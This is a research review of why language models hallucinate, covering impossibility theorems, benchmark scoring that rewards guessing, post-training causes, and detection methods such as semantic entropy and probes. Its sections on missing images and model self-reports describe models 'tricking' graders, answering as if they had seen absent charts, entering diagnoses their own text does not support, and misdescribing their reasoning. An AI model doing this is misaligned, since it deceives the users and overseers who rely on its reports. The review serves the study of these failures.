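Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model makes infinitely many errors, though this truth is not itself computable. They object to the practical conclusion because a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs even if the chance of ever meeting one of them is tiny.

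Suppose that inputs of length n have a total probability of 2^−n, so half of all inputs have length 1, a quarter have length 2, and so on. A model answers correctly up to length 40 and wrongly on every longer input. It therefore errs on infinitely many inputs, but their total probability is

2^−41 + 2^−42 + 2^−43 + … = 2^−40 ≈ 9.1 × 10^−13

or about one in 1.1 trillion. If people asked this model a billion questions a day, it would make a mistake about once every three years.

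The error rate depends on what people ask. If one input in a hundred were longer than 40, the same model would be wrong 1% of the time, but someone who deliberately sent it long inputs would get a wrong answer every time.

The paper's main theorem is that, for any truth and any distribution of inputs, a single training method will almost certainly bring the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, given enough correct examples. The method memorises every question in the training data with its answer, and outputs nothing for any other question. This works because there are only finitely many inputs up to any given length, and nearly all of the probability lies on inputs below some length.

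Memorisation is impossible in practice, because 26 letters and a space make about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues use it only as a tool for the proof, and they also show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about language. Their theorem shows that the diagonal argument doesn't rule out low hallucination rates, but it doesn't show that low rates are achievable in practice. If a real model hallucinates often, the cause therefore lies in its data or its algorithms. The memoriser fails only on questions missing from its data, and the singleton rate estimates how common those are.

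### Generating valid text without knowing the rules

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask whether an algorithm can learn to produce new valid statements from examples alone. They define a language as any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements about some subject. The algorithm starts with a list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long. An adversary secretly picks one of them and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each example, the algorithm must output a string it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether that string is valid. It succeeds if all of its outputs are valid from some step onwards.

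In one of the paper's examples, the candidates are sequences of integers with equal gaps. Some start at a particular number and others extend endlessly in both directions. After receiving 7 and 10, the algorithm can safely output 13, 16 and 19, because every candidate that contains 7 and 10 also contains those three numbers. It can do this without determining whether the language contains 4 or 8.

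Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that an algorithm generally cannot identify the language in this game. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can still generate from the language, whatever the list of candidates. Their algorithm discards every candidate that lacks one of the examples. From the rest, it selects those contained in every earlier surviving candidate on the list. These form a chain, each contained in the one before. The true language eventually joins the chain permanently, because any earlier candidate that lacks one of its strings is discarded when that string appears. Every later language in the chain is then a subset of the true one. The algorithm considers one more candidate at each step and generates from the last language in the chain so far, so its outputs eventually become valid and stay valid.

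The algorithm never detects that it has reached this point, and for an infinite list the theorem sets no limit on how long it takes. Still, the result shows that a system can go beyond its examples without error if the candidates have enough structure. This is consistent with Das and Srivastava's theorem, which assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If infinitely many people could have any combination of birthdays, there would be too many possible truths for a numbered list, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem would not apply.

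### The cost of covering the whole language

As the chain grows, the algorithm may generate from an ever smaller part of the true language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that if identification is impossible for a list of candidates, no algorithm can avoid invalid output on that list and also have breadth, which means being able to produce every valid string that was not in its training data. The proof needs a technical condition, which language models meet because they generate text token by token.

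If an algorithm had both properties, the set of strings it could produce would eventually match the unseen part of the true language exactly. Comparing the candidate languages with that set would identify the true one, which Gold and Angluin had ruled out. In the example with integers, an algorithm that has seen 7, 10 and 13 must either include 4, which is invalid if the language starts at 7, or exclude it and lack breadth if the language extends lower. If 4 later appears as an example, the algorithm faces the same choice about 1, and so on.

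A useful system doesn't need breadth in this sense. A legal assistant that could cite only well-documented cases would still help lawyers. But pretraining pushes models towards breadth, because it penalises them for ruling out real text. The theorem therefore applies better to a pretrained model than to a finished product. It also concerns only which strings a model can produce, not how often, so a false statement with a probability of one in a trillion counts as much as one that appears every day.

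The trade-off disappears if the algorithm also receives examples of invalid strings, which let it achieve both properties for every list of candidates. For instance, learning that 4 is invalid would rule out every candidate that extends endlessly downwards. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. Karpowicz cites a similar result for automated hallucination detectors.

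*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) changes the rules of the game so that an algorithm may make infinitely many errors, and measures the share of steps on which it errs in the long run. For example, an algorithm that errs only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes ten errors in the first thousand steps and twenty in the first million. It never stops making errors, but its long-run error rate is zero.

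The paper, from July 2026, proves that collections of candidate languages form a strict hierarchy by how few errors they allow. On some, an algorithm can achieve an error rate of zero but must still make infinitely many errors. For every rate above zero, there is a collection that allows that rate and nothing lower. On one, for example, the best possible algorithm is wrong on 10% of steps. On another, an adversary can prevent an algorithm from ever producing a valid new string. The endless roll of birthdays behaves this way, because the adversary can keep choosing dates that the algorithm has not guessed. The hierarchy remains even when algorithms can't lower their error rate by repeating a few correct strings.

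All these separations involve uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list. For any countable collection, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes only finitely many errors. The languages that computer programs can recognise are countable, so it is hard to say what a collection with a 10% error floor would be in practice. The hierarchy doesn't set a minimum error rate for case law or medicine.

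### Retrieval as an escape

Xu and colleagues write that their theorem about individual models does not apply to a model with access to external knowledge, which learns about the truth from more than training examples. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, a paper by Wang, Shi and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, proves a version of this exemption. It represents retrieval as an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the correct answer to any question. The paper constructs a truth on which every ordinary model fails, and proves that a model with the oracle makes no errors.

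The second half of the theorem is true by definition, because the oracle's answers define the truth and the model copies them. A real search engine may find nothing relevant or return a page that is wrong, and a model may misread a page that is right. In the paper's experiments, retrieval alone gave an accuracy of about 98.6% and scored 76.5% for robustness to 15% noise in the data.

A model and a fixed database together form a single program, so the diagonal argument applies to the pair as well. Retrieval can still help, because somebody has often written down the fact a user wants, and the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect an error on that particular fact.

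### A theorem about confidence

Karpowicz's theorem concerns how a model combines the knowledge held in its different parts. Ideally, the model would report its knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the parts supply, draw on every relevant part, and give the best answer its knowledge supports. No way of combining the parts' knowledge can meet all four conditions when the parts compete over the same fact.

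One version of the proof treats the parts as forecasters and uses Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages. Suppose two parts give the token that actually comes next probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The training penalty, −ln p, is 0.69 for their average probability of 0.5, while their separate penalties average 1.20. The first figure is lower whenever the two probabilities differ, and Karpowicz treats the gap as confidence that the parts did not supply.

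A correct answer can have this extra confidence too, and Karpowicz states that the theorem does not prove that any output is false. In the version for transformers, the networks behind current language models, the size of the gap also depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts, even though the division doesn't change the output. The theorem therefore has little bearing on whether developers can eliminate false statements.

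### Systems that may abstain

A system that is allowed to abstain need not hallucinate at all. Xu and colleagues accept this, and note that a model can refuse any number of questions before it answers one. Once it answers a question outside its training data, they say, it will hallucinate in some formal world. But their proof constructs that world so that the answer is wrong there, and the same answer may still be correct in the real world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats a refusal as a sign of incompleteness, which is a different failing from stating something false.

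The reply is that a system that always abstains is useless. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model" and so never hallucinates. But the halting checker described above does answer some questions, and it is never wrong. If it ran each program for a billion steps instead of a million, it could answer more questions, still without error, because it confirms each answer before giving it. A model asked for a birthday or a court case has no built-in way to do that.

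## Why do trained models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, but most tests that developers use to compare models give that reply no more credit than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucination survives post-training. Developers also train models on people's preferences, on facts the models had not already learned, and with rewards for finishing tasks, each of which encourages the models to answer even when they do not know.

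### Scoring that rewards guesses

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. OpenAI points out that a model that guesses "September 10" as someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has no chance. Over thousands of questions, the guessing model scores higher.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when only correct answers earn points and wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one of them must have some chance of being correct.

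Test scores shape models because developers use them to choose data, architectures and training methods. The effect is more direct when right-or-wrong scoring is the reward in reinforcement learning, because training then reinforces lucky guesses.

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined the ten tests used by four popular leaderboards to see how common this scoring is. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, for instance, has 2,294 real software problems and counts both a faulty fix and an admission of uncertainty as failures. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6. Some tests reward abstention, but they rarely count towards the headline score.

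Ranking models by accuracy can hide large differences in how many wrong answers they give. On SimpleQA, o4-mini ranks slightly above GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting as little as a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

Kalai and colleagues also ran both models with an instruction never to abstain. GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so the newer model had scored lower on accuracy only because it abstained. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

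### When an answer is worth the risk

The classic way to discourage guessing is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when p(1 + L) > L, or

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

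With no penalty, t is zero and any guess is worthwhile. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. A model with probability p of being correct earns p points on average by answering and t by abstaining, so it should again answer only if p > t. Giving 0.75 points for an abstention therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer.

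How confident a model should be before it answers depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Anthropic's "net score", which subtracts one point for each wrong answer, fixes the confidence threshold at 50% for every question. Kalai and colleagues instead propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question. A model could then guess on a quiz and hold back when errors are heavily penalized, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

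### An experiment with four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for adopting a simple consistency check to reduce hallucination. In February 2026 they put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the check, a model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first one. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". The idea is that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, whereas an invented answer, such as a birthday, often changes between attempts.

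The researchers scored the answers with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They did this under closed rubrics, where the question doesn't mention the scoring, and open rubrics, where it does. The table gives the average score per question for the two lowest penalties, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed, penalty 0 | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, penalty 0 | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
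| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column of scores shows plain accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the check, even though it prevents many errors. The difference between the first two columns is the share of questions answered wrongly. The check reduces this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 gives 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones with the check.

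With a penalty of 1, the check improves all four models' scores under both rubrics. It also helps slightly under the open rubric with no penalty. There, the question includes an instruction never to abstain, so when the two answers disagree, the system picks the better one instead of abstaining. The small gains in that column therefore come from the second attempt, not from abstention. The system can't switch to picking an answer in this way under a closed rubric, because it can't tell which scoring applies.

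At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The check raised their scores at these penalties too.

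The experiment was not designed to rank the four models, which ran on default settings with no adjustment for cost. The check also takes more computation, because each question requires two answers and a comparison instead of one answer.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

An open rubric is useful only if models respond to the numbers in it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of small open models from different stages of post-training, using the wording from Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold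 should make models abstain more.

The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their chances of being right, so Moon also supplied the probability. Each prompt included the model's earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold, and the model had to choose whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. Some models' choices also depended on their own assessment of the answer, so their results are harder to interpret.

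Frontier models seem to respond more to stated penalties, but unreliably. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 of them questions with stated penalties for wrong answers. In one version, a model lost 100 points for a wrong answer, so it should have answered only if it was more than 99% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also varied the penalty for errors. According to Moon's summary of this research, penalties had only a partial effect on abstention in the first study and hardly any in the second. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the confidence threshold was only 10%, so models can also be too cautious.

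These results show that a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is weighing the stakes, since one line about the format of the reply can produce it. They don't refute the case for open rubrics, because developers have had little reason so far to train models for them.

### Raters who prefer confident answers

Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and then use its scores to train the language model. If people prefer confident answers, the reward model learns to give them higher scores. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over an accurate one that hedges, so models learn to produce answers that look like knowledge.

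*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models are biased against uncertainty, using answers with added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". All the models tested preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with doubt expressed, when a good reward model should prefer the reverse. Their accuracy in picking the right answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty.

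Moon's data on open models support the same conclusion. In all four model families, training on preferences made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The gap between their average confidence and their accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. However, the same training stage improved all four families' scores on short-answer questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers. Greater confidence on multiple-choice questions therefore didn't lead to guessing that lowered scores on the short-answer questions.

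### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The sample responses used in supervised fine-tuning, a part of post-training, can contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. If a sample gives the birthday of someone the model learned nothing about in pretraining, it trains the model to state a specific date without any basis.

*PRISM* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which models hallucinated more as they learned unfamiliar training examples. According to research reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), when fine-tuned models don't know an answer, they imitate the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in their training data. If those responses are confident and specific, the model's answers will be too.

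Teaching a model new facts can also make it get facts it already knew wrong. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares limited capacity, imitation and interference between facts as explanations, and finds that interference is a main cause. After a model learned that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even when the model learned many facts of this kind. This is probably because the network represents "Bergadena" in much the same way as real city names, so changing what it stores about one affects the others.

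If unfamiliar facts cause hallucination, removing them from the sample responses should reduce it. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this on two small open models. The most effective method kept only claims that the original model could recall consistently. It reduced factual errors on two tests and made the models better at declining questions they couldn't answer. Unfamiliar facts in the sample responses would still encourage guessing even if every leaderboard test penalised wrong answers.

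### Reports on images and files that are missing

Reinforcement learning can also reward work that only looks finished. If a grader can't tell whether a model read a file or ran a program, a convincing false report gets the same reward as a true one. In its GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI acknowledges that models may learn to be overconfident or to "trick" fallible graders because success brings a high reward.

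To test whether its models admit when they cannot do a task, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time, for example by answering as if it had seen the chart. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In another test, where the web browsing tool returned only errors, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The two models differ in other ways too, but the size of the drop suggests that changing the reward can greatly change this behaviour.

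The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of about 34% for GPT-5.1 on the missing charts. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 54% when the prompt was flexible about the answer's format and 88.8% when it was strict, as in "Only output an integer". OpenAI says the model put following instructions ahead of abstaining. On ordinary ChatGPT traffic, however, deceptive responses fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2, so the missing-image test is a poor measure of the model's overall honesty.

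Other companies' models also describe images that are not there. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models questions about images in 20 subject areas without attaching any images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind researchers often use in tests, most models did so 90–100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from nonexistent scans and skin photographs, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis.

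Right-or-wrong scoring may encourage models to guess. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six popular tests of image understanding, four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The wording of a question often gives enough clues to guess the answer. Training on questions like these can therefore reward a model for describing an image it has not used.

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, found large differences between newer models in whether they guessed. The prompts stated falsely that an image was attached, gave the patient's age, sex and race, and asked for a diagnosis in a form with fixed fields. The models could leave the diagnosis field empty. GPT-5.4 named diseases for every type of patient and every type of image, though not in every reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always left the field empty.

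Claude Opus 4.7 also left the diagnosis field empty in most conditions, but when the patient was a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. Changing "mole" to "lesion" reduced this to zero. In 62 of the 94 replies, the written explanation included a note that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still contained melanoma. Hospital software that read only that field would have received the diagnosis without the warning. As with GPT-5.2 and the strict prompts, requiring a particular format seems to have led the model to give an answer that its own explanation did not support.

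### Objections to the incentive explanation

People who use a chatbot seldom say how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that closed rubrics, which don't state the penalty for errors, are closer to real use in that respect. A model that handles stated penalties perfectly could still guess when someone asks about the dose of a drug, because it would have to work out for itself that an error could be dangerous. Tests could measure this skill with a hidden penalty suited to each question, but someone would then have to assign a number to each kind of harm. Scoring answers only as correct, wrong or abstaining also provides no category for a useful reply such as "I would guess 1987, but check".

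Scoring reform also depends on many organisations acting together. OpenAI argues that the main tests have to change, because a few good hallucination tests have little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing. Until they change, a developer whose models abstain more will look worse. In the experiment with four models, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions under the closed rubric. It came last on accuracy, but second when the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer.

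Still, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and published the comparison itself. A developer can evidently accept a lower accuracy score before the leaderboards change, which makes it harder to say how much of the problem the leaderboards cause. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows that accuracy scores penalize one way of reducing errors, but does not show that developers have rejected such methods for that reason.

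A more fundamental problem is that penalties discourage only errors about which the model has some doubt. If a model assigns 95% confidence to a false answer, it should still answer under the threshold rule unless the penalty is at least 19 points. The consistency check has the same weakness, because it passes any error that the model makes twice. This is probably why Gemini 3 Pro still answered 9% of the questions wrongly with the check in place. Guo and Li's theory of limited memory predicts such errors, because it implies that a model will give some falsehoods the same confidence as facts. Better incentives could remove these errors only if training also gave the model a way to distinguish those falsehoods from facts.

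The invented images don't fit the comparison to a student guessing in an exam very well either. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 questions about images without providing the images. The model was markedly more accurate when the prompt didn't mention the missing image than when the prompt said it was missing and told the model to guess, although the model had the same information about the answer in both cases. If it had been guessing strategically all along, being told to guess should not have made it less accurate. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the prompt didn't mention the missing image, the model worked differently, as if the image were there. A penalty for wrong guesses may do little in such cases unless the model first detects that something is missing.

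## Can a model, or a detector, tell when an answer is made up?

Detectors can often identify when a model is guessing, because a guess tends to change when someone repeats the question and because the network processes unfamiliar names differently from familiar ones. Detectors do much worse when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Most studies of detection report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

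### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The simplest signal is the probability the model gave its answer, the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This probability depends on the answer's length and wording as well as its content. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, even if both state the same fact. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities corrects for length but not for wording. A model that reliably names France's capital may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris".

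Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested a method called P(True). The model answers a question several times, then is shown the list of answers and asked whether its best one is true. The score is the probability it gives to "true". The average AUROC was 0.698, about the same as the 0.691 for a measure based on the probabilities of whole answers. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may work better on today's models.

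A rating such as "I am 90% sure" is less direct, because the model generates it like any other text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that such ratings often don't match accuracy. Cash and Oppenheimer (2025) found that models became more overconfident after attempting a task, although the attempt should have given them some evidence of its difficulty. Post-training may be partly responsible, since Moon found that training on people's preferences increased overconfidence. Newer models also misjudge when to answer, as the frontier models did in Kalai and colleagues' experiment with stated penalties.

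Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model misreporting how it reached an answer. Claude adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths: one approximates the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the one, probably because it learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations. A confidence rating could likewise reflect how people talk about a kind of question rather than how the model reached its answer.

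### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. The software asks the model the question several times, usually ten in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, at a temperature of 1. Another language model then groups together answers that imply each other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer.

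The software then estimates the probability p of each group. It can add up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group, or simply count them, which works about equally well and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. The semantic entropy is

−Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the groups. One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers "KRAS G12D". Suppose ten samples split as follows.

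| Answer | Samples | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30, and ten with the same meaning would give 0, even if all ten were the wrong answer "KRAS G12D". The score applies to the whole question rather than to each answer, so the seven correct answers in the table get the same score as the three wrong ones.

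Longer texts need an extra step, because two versions of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim might answer. The original model answered each question three more times, and the researchers scored each claim by the average semantic entropy across its questions.

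### Tests of semantic entropy

In the original experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions covering trivia, biology, arithmetic and general knowledge. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. On 150 claims from biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people, semantic entropy also beat P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

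Some of the remaining errors come from the grouping step. When a model gave the launch date of a British satellite television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the software treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm. Li and Du also point out that the groups can depend on the order in which the software processes the answers. They propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

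Later results vary widely. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, barely better than chance. Its own method, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other features, reached 0.825 in its best run. The comparison needs some caution because it comes from the developers of a competing method, but the low score does show that the 2024 average doesn't hold for every set of questions.

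Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of consecutive false or unsupported claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for the later claims in a run than for the first. There were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones. A model's uncertainty about the next token rises when it begins a false claim, but falls by half within a single token. For example, a model that has invented a thesis title may then name a matching department with little uncertainty. A detector that relies on uncertainty is therefore better at finding the first error in a run than the errors that follow from it.

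### Errors that consistency checks cannot catch

No method that relies only on agreement between answers, including the two-answer check tested by Kalai and colleagues, can catch an error that the model makes every time, because the wrong answers all agree. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant for such errors, which include misconceptions copied from the training data and systematic mistakes in reasoning. They suggest extending it by rewording the question. This could expose some of these errors, since Kim and colleagues found that models often answer correctly after a rewording, but it would miss any that the model repeats under every rewording.

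Cheang and colleagues describe one way stable errors arise. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead it to give Chicago as his birthplace. By contrast, a model with no information about Brenda Johnston might give Portland as her birthplace, an answer with no real connection to her name.

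To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers asked Llama 3 and Mistral models for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in the Wikidata database. They then blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated", meaning it relied on something the model had learned about the name. They classed the other errors as "unassociated". The table shows AUROC figures for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers with the eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

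| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the network's activity at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

All three signals detect unassociated errors fairly well and associated errors poorly. Token probability is no better than chance on the associated ones. This difference may explain why results for semantic entropy vary so much between tests, since a test of mostly obscure questions will contain more of the errors that semantic entropy can detect.

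An AUROC of 0.69 can mean many false alarms in practice. At one setting, the classifier in the table caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of correct answers. If 100 out of 1,000 answers were errors of this kind, it would flag 60 of them and about 289 correct answers.

Associated errors made up 16% of the Llama model's errors overall and about 29% of its errors about the most famous people, as measured by Wikipedia page views. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, these errors will matter more in everyday use than in tests full of obscure names. The experiment used small models and only four types of question, so the exact shares may not apply to current chatbots.

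### Familiar names and the default refusal

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find patterns in these numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts. They can strengthen or weaken these patterns, called features, and see how the output changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) found features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They found the features with tools trained on the pretrained model, but changing the features also affected whether the chat version refused to answer, which suggests that post-training reused a mechanism from pretraining.

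Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. By default, a group of features makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. When someone asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress this reply, and the model answers the question. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate those features strongly enough, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

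The same thing can happen without any intervention if the model recognises a name but hasn't learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This mistaken activation may help explain invented references, since a model can recognise an author's name without having learned what the author wrote.

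The experiments support this account but don't show that it is complete. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. The researchers also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, so other parts of the network are probably involved.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) confirms that recognising a name is different from knowing facts about it. The study tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Measures of how widely a model's activations were spread, taken before it began its answer, separated real names from invented ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. The smallest model already scored close to the maximum, but under strict grading it gave correct answers for none of 42 well-known athletes, while the largest model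 gave correct answers for 19.

The same measures of internal familiarity failed to predict which answers were correct. Semantic entropy was worse than they were at spotting invented names (AUROC 0.71–0.83) but better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (up to 0.87). Familiarity measures can therefore help identify people the model has never come across, but they are little help in catching wrong details about famous people.

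### What probes of the network detect

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) improved on earlier methods by reading the activations at the exact tokens that contain the answer. They concluded that models encode information about the truth of their output, but their probes generalized only to tasks that required similar skills. Models seem to have no single internal signal for truth that a detector could read in every case.

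Some probes score very highly. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, reached an AUROC of 0.952 with one of the simplest classifiers. Almost all of the signal was a difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct examples, and detection fell to chance when they removed it. However, these results come from a controlled setting with paired examples, and Servedio et al. (2025) warn that studies of this type often use artificial statements that differ from what models write.

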